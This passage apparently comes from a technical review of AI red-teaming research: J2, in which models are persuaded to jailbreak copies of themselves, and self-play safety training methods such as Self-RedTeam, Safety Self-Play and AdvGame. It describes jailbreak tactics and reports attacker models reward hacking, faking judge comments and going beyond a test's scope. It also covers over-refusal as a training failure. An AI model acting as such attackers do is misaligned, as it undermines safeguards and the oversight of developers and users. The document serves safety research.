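Kritz and colleagues mention two possible causes, plain error and reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task the score is supposed to measure. In response, they had GPT-4o judge each attack in a separate conversation. For the published success rates, they added a second judge, whose instructions and verdicts the attacker never sees. An attack counts only if both judges accept it and the second gives it full marks. They also instructed the second judge to fail any attacker that fakes a judge's comment, so they evidently thought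 an attacker might do this.

The false successes may have come from the attacker's conversation history rather than from its weights making it blind to its own faults. The attacker graded itself at the end of a conversation in which someone had persuaded it to attack, briefed it and set it a goal. A fresh copy of the same model, shown only the target's replies, might have judged better. The remedy was to use GPT-4o as the judge, which always gave the judge a clean conversation and usually also made it a different model from the attacker. To find out which change mattered, Kritz and colleagues would have needed a judge with the attacker's weights and none of its history.

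The researchers' setup also doesn't fully separate the roles. When GPT-4o was the target, it was also the first judge. In the twelve-month test, the final judge for OpenAI's models also came from OpenAI. The researchers replaced GPT-4o with o3 as the second judge because GPT-4o's judgments matched people's less closely, and they left GPT-4o out of the human red-teaming trials because they found it less reliable than the red-teamers.

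This kind of overlap also occurs outside J2. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a system for reproducing published attacks, cites a reported success rate of 82.2% against GPT-4, with GPT-4 also acting as the judge. Gao (2026) observes in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that almost every paper on jailbreaks and prompt injection relies on an automated judge for its success rate. The problem is more pressing for self-attack, because the easiest way to run such a test is to use one model as attacker, target and judge.

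### Second thoughts and confused roles

A model that has been persuaded to act as an attacker may later refuse. Kritz and colleagues noticed this "regret" in some attackers, most often in the first planning stage and most often with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The program checks the attacker's plan for stock phrases of refusal and, when it finds one, sends a fixed message that refers back to the earlier persuasion. The refusal stays in the attacker's conversation. In most cases, the attacker resumed work after this message.

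The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. It might agree in the turn after the reminder, but it often went back to refusing a few turns later. The persuasion measurement described earlier checked for refusals only in the model's next reply, so it could wrongly count the June version as willing.

A reluctant attacker would probably have a low success rate against itself, even if the target's safeguards were weak. Results against other targets help distinguish a reluctant attacker from a robust target. Reluctance cannot be the main reason for the October version's low success rate against itself, because that version jailbroke GPT-4o on 91% of the same goals. Gemini's 24% success rate confirms that the copy was a hard target.

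DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, failed differently, by misunderstanding its role. J2 assigns the attacker's role with a long prompt that was developed on other models, so the failure may reflect the prompt more than DeepSeek-R1 itself. Another study, listed in a vulnerability database kept by Promptfoo, a maker of testing tools, did use the model as an attacker.

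GPT-4o's poor attacks, the June Claude's refusals and DeepSeek-R1's confusion would all lower the self-attack success rate without making the target any harder to jailbreak. A developer who wants to use self-attack as a safety test has to rule them out first.

### A detour around refusal training

J2 shows that a model may refuse almost every direct request for harmful help and still agree to help test another model's safeguards. An adversary can therefore concentrate on making the model willing to red-team, then have it attack a copy of itself. Scale AI calls this an overlooked way for safeguards to fail.

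Using a jailbroken model as the attacker is attractive mostly because it saves human labor. A person who jailbreaks a model by hand must start again with each new goal. Kritz and colleagues allowed their human experts up to 90 minutes per goal, so 200 goals could take 300 hours. J2's persuasion takes skill to write, but once written, it can be reused for every goal and nearly every model.

Persuading a model to attack a copy of itself does not switch off the copy's refusal training. If the persuasion works with probability r, and the persuaded attacker then breaks its copy on a given goal with probability a, the whole attack succeeds with probability r × a. This can be no higher than a, which was 0.91 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.145 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's willingness to red-team helped an adversary little against Claude itself, but much more against GPT-4o.

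A developer cannot prevent these attacks just by making its own model refuse to red-team, because an adversary can use another company's model instead. In J2's results, other companies' models did just as well on average as a copy of the target. Using a copy is convenient because the adversary needs access to only one model.

Training models to refuse all red-teaming would deprive safety researchers of a useful tool, and it is hard to decide which requests a model should refuse because red-teaming is legitimate work. In one debrief, Gemini described the catastrophic consequences that would follow if a model gave out the plans Gemini was trying to obtain, and then decided to push further. Kritz and colleagues consider it debatable whether this is misalignment. Gemini believed, correctly, that it was helping with a safety test.

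Kritz and colleagues report that some J2 attackers were surprisingly aggressive and at times went beyond the scope of the test. If the target could run code or use the internet, such an attacker might cause real damage while trying to prove that damage was possible, so the researchers recommend running J2 only where the target cannot affect anything outside the test.

The alternative is to make the target more robust, which lowers *a* for every attacker, related or not. A developer who does this can tolerate a model that is willing to red-team. The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest that willingness can change a great deal between releases, so a model's unwillingness is a poor final safeguard.

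Scale AI published the method but kept the persuasive text private to prevent direct misuse. The company also argues that any dedicated team could have discovered such techniques. Without the text, outsiders can't easily repeat the exact test on later models. Even if they could, a refusal from a 2026 model might mean only that its developer had trained it against that text.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* covers 15 models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and reports multi-turn attack success rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate was more than 54 percentage points higher over several turns than in one. Some recent models are therefore still easy targets for the kind of conversation J2 relies on, but these results don't show whether they would be willing to act as attackers.

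Wallace and colleagues got GPT-5.5 to attack GPT-5.1 with only a prompt, so a recent model can attack a related one. They did this inside OpenAI, where researchers can use versions of a model that the public cannot. It is unknown whether an outsider could still persuade a 2026 model to attack its own copy. To find out, researchers would need to measure how often the same model refuses a set of harmful requests and how often it refuses to help red-team for those requests, with equal effort at persuasion in both cases.

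## One model trained as both attacker and defender

In IRIS and J2, the attacker and defender kept their original weights. Self-RedTeam instead has a model learn from its attacks on itself, so that one set of weights improves in both roles. Liu and colleagues first described it in June 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They aim to make the defender safer, and use the attacker to give it harder requests to train on.

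If a model misses some of its own weaknesses when it attacks itself, it isn't trained to defend against them, and they remain in the finished model. The most informative test of self-play therefore uses an attacker that took no part in the training.

### How Self-RedTeam works

The seed requests come from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts. Each exchange has five steps:

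1. The program gives the model the attacker's instructions and a seed request.
2. The model reasons privately about how to disguise the request, then writes a new version of it.
3. In a separate conversation, the same model receives the new version with the defender's instructions. It reasons privately and replies.
4. WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion weights, labels whether the new request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.
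5. The program turns these labels into a reward for each role and updates the weights, using batches that mix both roles' outputs.

Liu and colleagues used 26,000 seed prompts, half of them harmful. The attacker rewrites half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. The rest go to the defender unchanged, so it also trains on plain requests.

The main reward has two parts, one for harm and one for refusal. If h and f are their sizes, the defender earns the following:

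| Request, as labelled | Defender's reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f |
| Harmful | Safe answer | h − f |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − f |
| Harmless | Safe answer | h + f |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − f |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −h + f |

The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. The attacker can win by drawing out a harmful answer or tricking the defender into refusing a harmless request.

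The harmless requests matter because a defender that saw only harmful ones could win every exchange by refusing everything. Safety training can cause such excessive refusal. Liu and colleagues also tested LLM-LAT, a method that trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activity. It made Llama 3.1 8B very hard to jailbreak, but the share of safe requests the model answered on XSTest, a test of excessive refusal, fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

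Two smaller rewards supplement the main one. Both roles earn a reward for keeping their reasoning and answer in the required format. The attacker also earns one when WildGuard puts the rewritten request in the same class, harmful or harmless, as the seed. Without this second reward, the attacker could turn every harmless seed into a harmful request, and the defender would get no reward for answering.

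### Keeping the two learning signals apart

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that scored above average. When one model plays both attacker and defender, the result depends on which average the training program uses.

Suppose a win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns −1, and the attacker wins one exchange in five. The attacker's average reward is then −0.6 and the defender's is 0.6. If the program averaged rewards across both roles, the result would be 0. Compared with that average, most of the attacker's outputs would count as bad and most of the defender's as good, largely because of the role that produced them.

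Self-RedTeam instead subtracts each role's own average and divides by that role's standard deviation, which is 0.8 for both roles in this example. A successful attack then scores 2 and a failed one −0.5. A successful defence scores 0.5 and a failed one −2. Each role's scores average zero, and the rare successful attacks and failed defences have the strongest effect on the weights. Liu and colleagues found that normalising the roles separately was critical to learning both in one model.

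The program also penalises drift from the starting model, as Perez and colleagues did with Gopher. Liu and colleagues recommend also training the model on 30,000 of the starting model's ordinary answers during self-play, because self-play alone made its conversation worse.

The Self-RedTeam paper gives two reasons for using one model. The first is memory. Adding a second model would require much more of it, whereas Self-RedTeam uses no more than ordinary safety training, though it takes 44–48% longer than that training even without the extra conversation data. The paper also argues that a model playing against itself can find and correct its own blind spots, instead of adapting too closely to one outside attacker's habits. It doesn't compare Self-RedTeam with a two-model version, so its experiments don't test the second argument.

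Because the attacker and defender share weights, anyone who downloads the trained defender also has the trained attacker, and needs only the attacker's instructions to use it. Liu and colleagues suggest restricting downloads, monitoring the model with classifiers, and adding a standing instruction to refuse requests in the attacker's format.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

The theory behind Self-RedTeam describes a game between an attacker with strategy π_A and a defender with strategy π_D. A reward model r rates each attack y_A and reply y_D between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one at least 0. A plain refusal scores exactly 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. The attacker tries to lower the average rating and the defender to raise it:

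min over π_A, max over π_D, of E[r(y_A, y_D)]

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. According to Theorem 1 in Liu and colleagues' paper, if the game reaches such an equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. An attacker that always sent this prompt would push the average rating down to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the average at equilibrium would also be −1. But a defender that refused everything would score 0 against any attacker. The equilibrium defender could therefore gain by switching to refusal, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

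The proof assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, but language models usually choose among possible replies at random. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a rival training method, points out that the theorem then guarantees safety only on average. For example, a defender might answer a prompt with an excellent safe reply, rated 1, half the time and an unsafe reply, rated −1, the other half. Its average rating of 0 meets the bound, even though half its replies are unsafe.

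This game also differs from the one in training. If h and f are equal, a harmful answer to a request labelled harmless earns 0, the same as a refusal, so a reward of zero or more would no longer mean that the reply was safe.

Liu and colleagues treat the smaller rewards as limits on which strategies the players may use, and argue that the theorem still holds. For example, the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. But the proof relies on an attacker that always sends the same damaging prompt and a defender that always refuses, and the limits rule out both. A repaired proof would at least have to assume that some permitted defender can answer harmless requests and still be safe on every prompt.

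### Why training may not reach it

Liu and colleagues state that Theorem 1 describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one. There are three reasons to expect that training will fall short.

The proof assumes the attacker can choose any text. The trained attacker only rewrites seeds, in one message, and the penalty for drift discourages it from writing very differently from the starting model. If the trained attacker finds each token of a 100-token attack about 2.7 times as likely as the starting model did, the penalty is 1 point of reward. Training also ends after 200 steps. More fundamentally, reinforcement learning can strengthen only the attacks that the model happens to write, so the defender never learns to resist a damaging prompt that the attacker never writes. The theorem assumes the attacker has no such blind spots, so it cannot show that self-play removes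 them.

"Safe" also means safe according to the judge. If WildGuard classifies a kind of harmful answer as harmless, training doesn't discourage the defender from giving it, and even reaching a perfect equilibrium wouldn't correct this.

The last reason concerns the shared weights. Let V be the defender's average reward, and suppose the attacker and defender had separate weights, θ_A and θ_D. At a smooth equilibrium, the attacker could not lower V by a small change to θ_A, and the defender could not raise it by a small change to θ_D, so both slopes, ∂V/∂θ_A and ∂V/∂θ_D, would be zero.

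With one set of weights, setting aside the normalisation and the smaller rewards, the update follows

∂V/∂θ_D − ∂V/∂θ_A

This is zero whenever the two slopes are equal, even if neither is zero. Training can therefore settle at a point where each role could still improve, because the change that would help one would hurt the other equally. Paulus and colleagues object to shared weights partly because of this kind of entanglement. It is unclear how often this happens, since a large model can behave very differently under different instructions and may have the capacity for two nearly independent strategies.

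The theorem does not support sharing weights, because its two players are separate and the result would apply equally to two unrelated models.

### How much safer the models became

Liu and colleagues trained four instruction-following models and an "abliterated" version of Llama 3.1 8B, with its weights edited to remove refusals. They tested the models on WildJailbreak's adversarial requests, which disguise either a harmful or a harmless purpose. They also trained a defender-only version of each model on a fixed set of requests. For every trained model in this table, training also included ordinary answers.

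| Model | Harmful: before training | Harmful: after fixed requests | Harmful: after self-play | Harmless answered: before | Harmless answered: after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 99.2% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 98.4% | 93.6% |
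| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 99.2% | 80.6% |

The columns headed "Harmful" give the attack success rate. Self-play halved it to 37.2% for Qwen2.5-14B, and the model still answered almost all the harmless requests. But the rate is still far above zero, which is what it would be at the theorem's equilibrium.

Ordinary training on fixed requests produced 64% to 90% of the improvement, depending on the model. Self-play added 4.5 to 19.2 percentage points.

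Even that addition may have little to do with the competition between the roles. The defender-only models trained on a fixed set of undisguised seed requests, while the self-play models saw thousands of disguised ones. A defender might have gained as much from requests rewritten by a frozen copy of the model. Liu and colleagues would have needed to train a defender against such a copy to find out.

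The choice of test also favours self-play. The seeds and the test both come from WildJailbreak, and WildGuard was the judge in both training and this test. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona without rules, self-play's rates were slightly worse than those for fixed requests, by no more than a point, for all four models with their safety training intact. Without the practice on ordinary answers, self-play did better on DAN for the three Qwen models and worse for Llama.

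That extra practice also made Qwen2.5-14B easier to jailbreak. Self-play without it cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak to 27.2%, ten points lower than the recommended version. But the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares its answers with a stronger model's, fell from 36.9 to 21.0 without the practice, and was 38.1 with it. The practice is recommended despite the lost robustness so that people will still want to use the model.

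Private reasoning also helps the model answer harmless requests. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained by self-play without private reasoning or ordinary answers, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell to 2.4%, but the model answered only 52.8% of the disguised harmless requests. With private reasoning, the attack success rate was 14.0% and the model answered 85.2% of those requests.

Liu and colleagues checked whether their models had merely learned to exploit WildGuard's errors. They retrained Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and tested it with WildGuard. The attack success rate was 44.1%, a little lower than the 48.9% from training with WildGuard itself. If the defender had mainly exploited WildGuard's errors, the rate should have been higher after training with a different judge.

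Wen and colleagues independently tested the released Qwen models, using Qwen3Guard as the judge. On WildJailbreak's harmful requests, the rate for the 14B model fell from 58.3% to 40.2%. The improvement held up under a different judge, but the reduction was about 31%, compared with 50% in the original test.

### A moving target and a wider range of attacks

Perez and colleagues' attacker collapsed into variations on a single question when it trained against a chatbot that never changed. Liu and colleagues reproduced this kind of collapse and compared training against a fixed target with self-play. They took about 250 attacks from late in training with each method and had GPT-4o assign each attack to one of 35 known tactics.

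The attacker that trained against a fixed defender used one tactic, placing the request inside a detailed story, in 86.3% of cases. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, probably because the defender learns to resist whichever tactic the attacker uses most, so the attacker has to find another.

The attacker in self-play shared every weight with its target throughout training and still varied its approach, which is evidence against the idea that sharing weights causes mode collapse. It doesn't show that sharing weights helps, because the defender was also changing, and a separate defender that learned might have kept the attacks just as varied.

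The variety also has limits, since five of the 35 tactics account for 99% of the self-play attacks. When variety is measured by how similar the attacks are in meaning, self-play attacks are only about 4% more varied than those of the untrained starting model. So self-play mostly preserved the model's original variety, which training against a fixed target would have destroyed.

Some evidence suggests that the attacks themselves were new. Liu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a model. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. The starting abliterated Llama had a perplexity of 8.6 on attacks written before self-play and 24.7 on attacks written after it, so the trained attacker was writing text that the original model would have been much less likely to write.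 High perplexity alone doesn't make an attack good, since nonsense is also surprising.

In a sample from the middle and end of training, the Llama 3.1 8B attacker still refused to write 25.3% of the attacks, while the Qwen attackers refused at most 0.11%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's stronger general tendency to refuse, which carries over into the attacker's role because the two roles share weights.

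The abliterated Llama refused 7.2% of the time as an attacker. Liu and colleagues take this lower rate as a sign that training partly overcomes the habit of refusing. But this model rarely refused to begin with, so it may instead have learned to refuse as a defender and then wrongly done the same as an attacker. Measuring its refusals as an attacker before training would show which explanation is right. Both Llama models still became more robust, so an attacker that sometimes refuses can be useful for training.

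### Attackers from outside the training

By the end of training, the defender gave harmless replies in almost every exchange with its own attacker. Liu and colleagues then tested the three Qwen models against outside attack methods. PAIR and AutoDAN both attack with a single message. AutoDAN creates its message by combining and altering earlier prompts.

X-Teaming splits a harmful request into questions that each look innocent and asks them over several turns. GPT-4o planned the attacks and Qwen2.5-32B carried them out. The test used 50 HarmBench behaviours, with ten plans for each and three turns per conversation.

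| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before | 88% | 29.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after self-play | 62% | 14.8% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 88% | 30.5% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after self-play | 80% | 18.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before | 76% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after self-play | 66% | 10.8% | 10.5% |

Self-play gave useful protection against the single-message attacks, cutting PAIR's success rate by 39–51%. It did much less against X-Teaming, which still succeeded on 62–80% of the behaviours. The drops for the two larger models amount to four and five behaviours out of 50, which could easily be chance.

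Wen and colleagues ran X-Teaming on the released 7B model and found even less improvement. At least one of ten attacks succeeded on 94.9% of requests before self-play and 89.9% afterwards. The share of individual attacks that worked fell only from 50.7% to 50.4%. Wen and colleagues have a competing method to promote, but the figures from Liu and colleagues also show little improvement.

These results are strong evidence that a model can become very good at resisting its own attacks and still be easy for others to break. They don't prove that sharing weights between attacker and defender caused this. X-Teaming used ten plans per behaviour, three turns and help from GPT-4o, while the attacker in training had one message. The defender therefore lacked practice with conversations in which no single message looks harmful. A separate attacker limited to one message might have left the same gap.

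Long searches can also find single-message attacks that defeat the trained model. Wen and colleagues tested the 7B model with AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies. With GPT-4o as the judge, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate was 75.0% before self-play and 66.9% after. Success rates fell further for simpler methods such as TAP, which dropped from 63.8% to 40.0%.

A developer could respond by using more varied opponents. Wallace and colleagues do this with GPT-Red, which trains on a larger scale against several defenders at once.

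### Learning from past failures

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trains one set of weights in both roles. Its method, Safety Self-Play, adds a memory of past failures, because a model trained only against its current self may lose its resistance to older attacks.

The attacker starts from one of 5,000 harmful goals and writes an attack, and the defender replies. A judge scores the reply from 1, a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, full compliance. The rewards are

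attacker: (score − 1) / 4

defender: (5 − score) / 4

The attacker's and defender's rewards always add up to 1. If either role earns less than 0.5, the program stores the case in that role's own pool. It stores the goal when the attacker fails and the successful attack when the defender fails.

To choose a case for another attempt, the program calculates a priority for each case i:

(1 − rᵢ) + c × √(ln N / (nᵢ + 1))

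Here rᵢ is the latest reward on the case, nᵢ is the number of times the program has replayed it, N is the number of cases in the pool, and c is √2. The first term gives priority to bad failures, and the second to cases that have rarely been replayed. A case leaves the pool when its reward reaches 0.5.

Each pool settles at about 80 cases. At that size, the second term is 2.96 for a case that the program has never replayed and 2.09 for one it has replayed once. The first term can differ by at most 0.5 between cases, so a new failure always comes before a replayed one, however serious the replayed one is. Severity affects the order only among cases that have been replayed a similar number of times.

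Without the memory, the attacker's and defender's rewards swung back and forth around 0.5 with no lasting progress, but with it both tended to rise. The two rewards for a single exchange add up to 1 and cannot rise together, so this presumably reflects progress on the stored cases.

Wang and colleagues report much larger improvements than Liu and colleagues. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 80.4% to 2.4%. The success rate of GCG, which searches for effective strings of tokens, fell from 85.2% to 1.7%. In the main table, none of six outside attacks succeeded more than 8.8% of the time on any of the four trained models, but an accompanying table lists one of these rates as 10.1% instead of 5.1%.

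Before any training, PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B was 30.5% in Liu and colleagues' test, 44.4% in Wen and colleagues' and 80.4% in Wang and colleagues'. The tests evidently differed a great deal in their goals, settings or judges, so their results don't show that Safety Self-Play is ten times as effective as Self-RedTeam.

Another reason for caution is that Wang and colleagues used the same 1–5 scoring scheme to train and test the defender. Their six attacks also work mainly through a single message, and they did not try X-Teaming or a similar multi-turn attack. This is the most important missing test because Self-RedTeam was weakest against multi-turn attacks.

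The training goals are all harmful, so nothing in the defender's reward discourages excessive refusal. After training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 25.3% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, a test of unnecessary refusals. Models with four other defences refused 29.6–36.2%, but Wang and colleagues give no figure for the undefended model, so the effect of training on unnecessary refusals is unknown. Training lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 79.5 to 72.6, whereas Self-RedTeam left MMLU scores almost unchanged.

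Wang and colleagues ran the comparison that Liu and colleagues left out. They trained one version with separate models for attacker and defender, and another with a single model but no memory. The table averages the success rates of the six attacks.

| Model | No defence | Two separate models | One model, no memory | One model with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
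| Vicuna-7B | 81.3% | 11.3% | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.4% | 5.9% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| Mistral 3 8B | 74.9% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 5.3% |

The shared model did better than two separate ones in every case, by 2.7 to 4.8 points. Practice as an attacker may teach a model to recognise attacks, and a defender with the same weights benefits directly from that practice. But training with two separate models had already cut the average attack success rate by 86–92%, so sharing accounts for only a small part of the protection. The shared model also receives updates from both roles, so unless the separate defender had as many updates, the difference could reflect the amount of training. Other researchers prefer two models, to avoid conflicts between the roles. *ACEA* (2026), a paper on a system for matching attackers with defenders, lists joint training methods of both kinds.

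Wang and colleagues also tested their attacker, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained only against itself, on other models. It succeeded on 83.5% of HarmBench goals against Vicuna-7B, 84.5% against Qwen3-8B, 59.0% against GPT-4o and 31.5% against Claude 3.5. Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained by other researchers, came within two points of it on every target. The skills a model learns by attacking itself therefore transfer well to other models. Qwen3-8B, a newer relative of the attacker, was about as easy to break as the unrelated Vicuna, and Jailbreak-R1 broke it about as often.

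## The argument for giving attacker and defender separate weights

Wang and colleagues found a small advantage for one shared model, but Paulus and colleagues recommend two. Their system, AdvGame, came out of Meta in December 2025. Like Self-RedTeam, it trains an attacker and a defender at the same time, but each has its own weights and reward. They accept that self-play may suit cooperative tasks, such as a teacher model setting mathematics problems for a student, but argue that sharing weights causes problems in safety training, where the roles have conflicting aims.

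### How one role's learning could damage the other

The paper argues in a single sentence that sharing weights between attacker and defender can entangle their objectives, leak gradients between the roles and bias exploration. (A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would improve a reward fastest.) Its only example is an attacker that refuses to write harmful attacks.

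The first problem with shared weights is entanglement. Suppose a small change to the weights makes the model more likely to refuse anything about poisons. The model gives fewer harmful answers when defending, which raises its average reward in that role by 0.10, but it sometimes refuses to write the attack when attacking, which lowers its average reward in that role by 0.04. If the roles had separate weights, training would make this change in the defender but not in the attacker. With shared weights, the change affects both roles, and because its net effect on reward is positive, training makes it and the attacker gets worse.

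Training the attacker can also change the defender when the two share weights. Suppose the attacker wins by hiding a request inside a long story, and the update makes the model more likely to write stories with harmful detail. The defender may then include more of that detail when a user asks for a crime story, even though its own training didn't reward this.

Biased exploration matters because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes. An attacker that attempts an attack on some subject 20% of the time and otherwise refuses will make about six attempts in 32 responses, and a few may succeed. If a defender update cuts the attempt rate to 1%, the chance of even one attempt in 32 responses is about 28%. When every response is a refusal with the same low reward, training has no better example to reinforce, so the attacker keeps refusing.

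Liu and colleagues compare two saved versions of a Llama model from different Self-RedTeam training runs. One had begun to refuse attack-writing by step 200 and declined to rewrite a harmless question about the history of Cambodia, while the other refused nothing. As a defender, the refusing version gave fewer harmful replies on WildJailbreak (26.2% against 33.2%) and answered slightly fewer harmless requests (80.8% against 84.4%). A general tendency to refuse would produce this pattern, but the differences are within the normal variation between runs.

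The attacker's reluctance can also come from earlier safety training. Paulus and colleagues found that the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B refused to write attacks, so they used an abliterated copy as AdvGame's Llama attacker. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, who also train the two roles separately, observed in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) that safety-trained reasoning models often recognise the attacker's task as adversarial and censor themselves. They added a reward that penalises this. Separate weights let a developer start the attacker from a model that refuses less, and they keep the defender's training from reinforcing the attacker's refusals.

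Paulus and colleagues also argue in a footnote that a model able to generate harmful attacks with the right prompting "will necessarily be unsafe when used as a Defender". Self-RedTeam uses one model for both roles, but with two models the developer can release the defender and withhold the attacker. However, J2 got ordinary commercial models to write jailbreaks without any attack training, so separate weights reduce this risk but don't remove it.

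### Why the attacker's reward is not the defender's loss

Self-RedTeam's main reward is zero-sum, so the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. Paulus and colleagues think this makes the attacker's task too easy. An attacker could win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which neither answers a request helpfully nor properly refuses a harmful one. The defender would then learn to resist confusion instead of misuse.

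AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for making the defender treat a request as the wrong kind:

| Original request | Defender earns reward for | Attacker earns reward for |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflecting | Getting the defender to comply |
| Harmless | Complying | Getting the defender to deflect |

Deflecting means offering safe information on a related subject, which the judge is instructed to rate above a flat refusal. Gibberish scores poorly as both compliance and deflection, so neither model benefits from producing it. The attacker must also keep the meaning of the original request. A separate check tests for this, and an attack that fails it can never score higher than one that passes.

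The gibberish objection applies better to judges that rate quality than to Self-RedTeam, which uses a classifier's labels for harm and refusal. The classifier would probably label gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal. A defender that answered a harmless request with gibberish would then earn the maximum reward, so Self-RedTeam's weakness may be that it doesn't penalize the defender for nonsense.

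A developer could also change the rewards without separating the weights, or separate the weights without changing the rewards. For example, they could use AdvGame's rewards with one shared model, or train two separate models on a zero-sum reward.

### Judging replies in pairs

In many systems, a judge scores one reply at a time. Paulus and colleagues distrust such scores because there is no objective measure of harm to check them against, and because a judge may score some subjects more strictly than others. A model in training can exploit these inconsistencies. AdvGame's judge instead compares two replies and picks the better one.

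The mathematics assumes that each reply y has a hidden quality R(y), and that the chance of y beating y′ is

σ(R(y) − R(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Only the difference counts. A judge that is two points too generous to every reply on a subject still ranks those replies correctly.

Each round of training then runs as follows:

1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and writes two disguised versions.
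2. A judge discards any version that has lost the original meaning.
3. The defender writes two replies to each remaining version, without seeing the original request.
4. The judge picks the better reply to each version.
5. The judge compares the two attacks by looking at the defender's better reply to each, so the attacker practises against a slightly improved defender.
6. The program updates the defender on its pairs of replies and the attacker on its pairs of attacks.

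The update is a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of winners and losers. For a winning reply w and a losing reply l to the same prompt x, it reduces

−log σ( β × log [ π(w|x) π₀(l|x) / ( π₀(w|x) π(l|x) ) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from and β is 0.1. The value is 0.69 at the start, when the two models are identical. It falls as the trained model makes winners more likely, and losers less likely, than the starting model did. The attacker has the same formula with attacks in place of replies.

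The texts in steps 1 and 3 come from running averages of each model's weights over recent updates. This averaging smooths out sudden changes and turns out to matter a great deal.

Paulus and colleagues also prove that their game has a unique equilibrium. The proof assumes that training can set the reply to each prompt freely and independently. Under that assumption, what a model learns under the attacker's instructions can't affect its replies under the defender's, so the theory gives no reason to prefer two models to one.

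### Robustness and usefulness after training

Paulus and colleagues trained two defenders, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on undisguised requests from WildJailbreak. A larger model from the same family acted as the judge. They compared the results with the original models and with Self-RedTeam. For Self-RedTeam, they used the Qwen model that Liu and colleagues had released and trained a Llama model with the published code.

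In this table, the HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN columns give success rates for fixed sets of jailbreaks, with GPT-4o as the judge. PAIR and GCG adapt their attacks to each model. Arena-Hard measures the quality of ordinary answers.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | PAIR | GCG | Harmless requests answered | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 45.0% | 61.6% | 100.0% | 55.5 |
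| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 37.2% | 23.4% | 98.4% | 52.2 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 7.2% | 25.3% | 94.4% | 61.3 |
| Llama, original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 49.3% | 42.5% | 42.8% | 98.8% | 33.6 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 32.3% | 23.7% | 25.3% | 72.8% | 13.6 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 42.0% | 9.1% | 24.4% | 69.9% | 41.0 |

AdvGame's Qwen model is far more robust than Self-RedTeam's against every attack tested except GCG, which uses unreadable strings of tokens that AdvGame does not train against. Its ordinary answers are about as good as the original model's, scoring higher on Arena-Hard but slightly lower on AlpacaEval 2 (27.6 against 29.9). The Llama results are more mixed. Self-RedTeam's model resists DAN better, and AdvGame's refuses about 30% of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. Paulus and colleagues attribute these refusals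 to the Llama attacker, which they consider too weak to write convincing harmless requests for the defender to train on.

The Llama version of Self-RedTeam retrained for the AdvGame paper may also represent the method poorly. It scores 13.1 on AlpacaEval 2, down from 29.9 for the original model. Liu and colleagues report a much smaller fall for their own Llama model, from 24.7 to 21.4. They also trained their model on ordinary answers, and the AdvGame paper does not specify whether the retrained copy was trained on them too.

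AdvGame's attacker is useful in its own right. With ten prompts per goal and no feedback, it jailbroke the original Qwen model on 55.6% of HarmBench goals, more than PAIR's 45.0%. It succeeded on 40.9% of goals against Self-RedTeam's Qwen model and 11.3% against the defender it had trained with.

All these attacks use a single message. Paulus and colleagues did not test X-Teaming, the multi-turn attack that worked best against Self-RedTeam, so it is unclear whether AdvGame resists it better.

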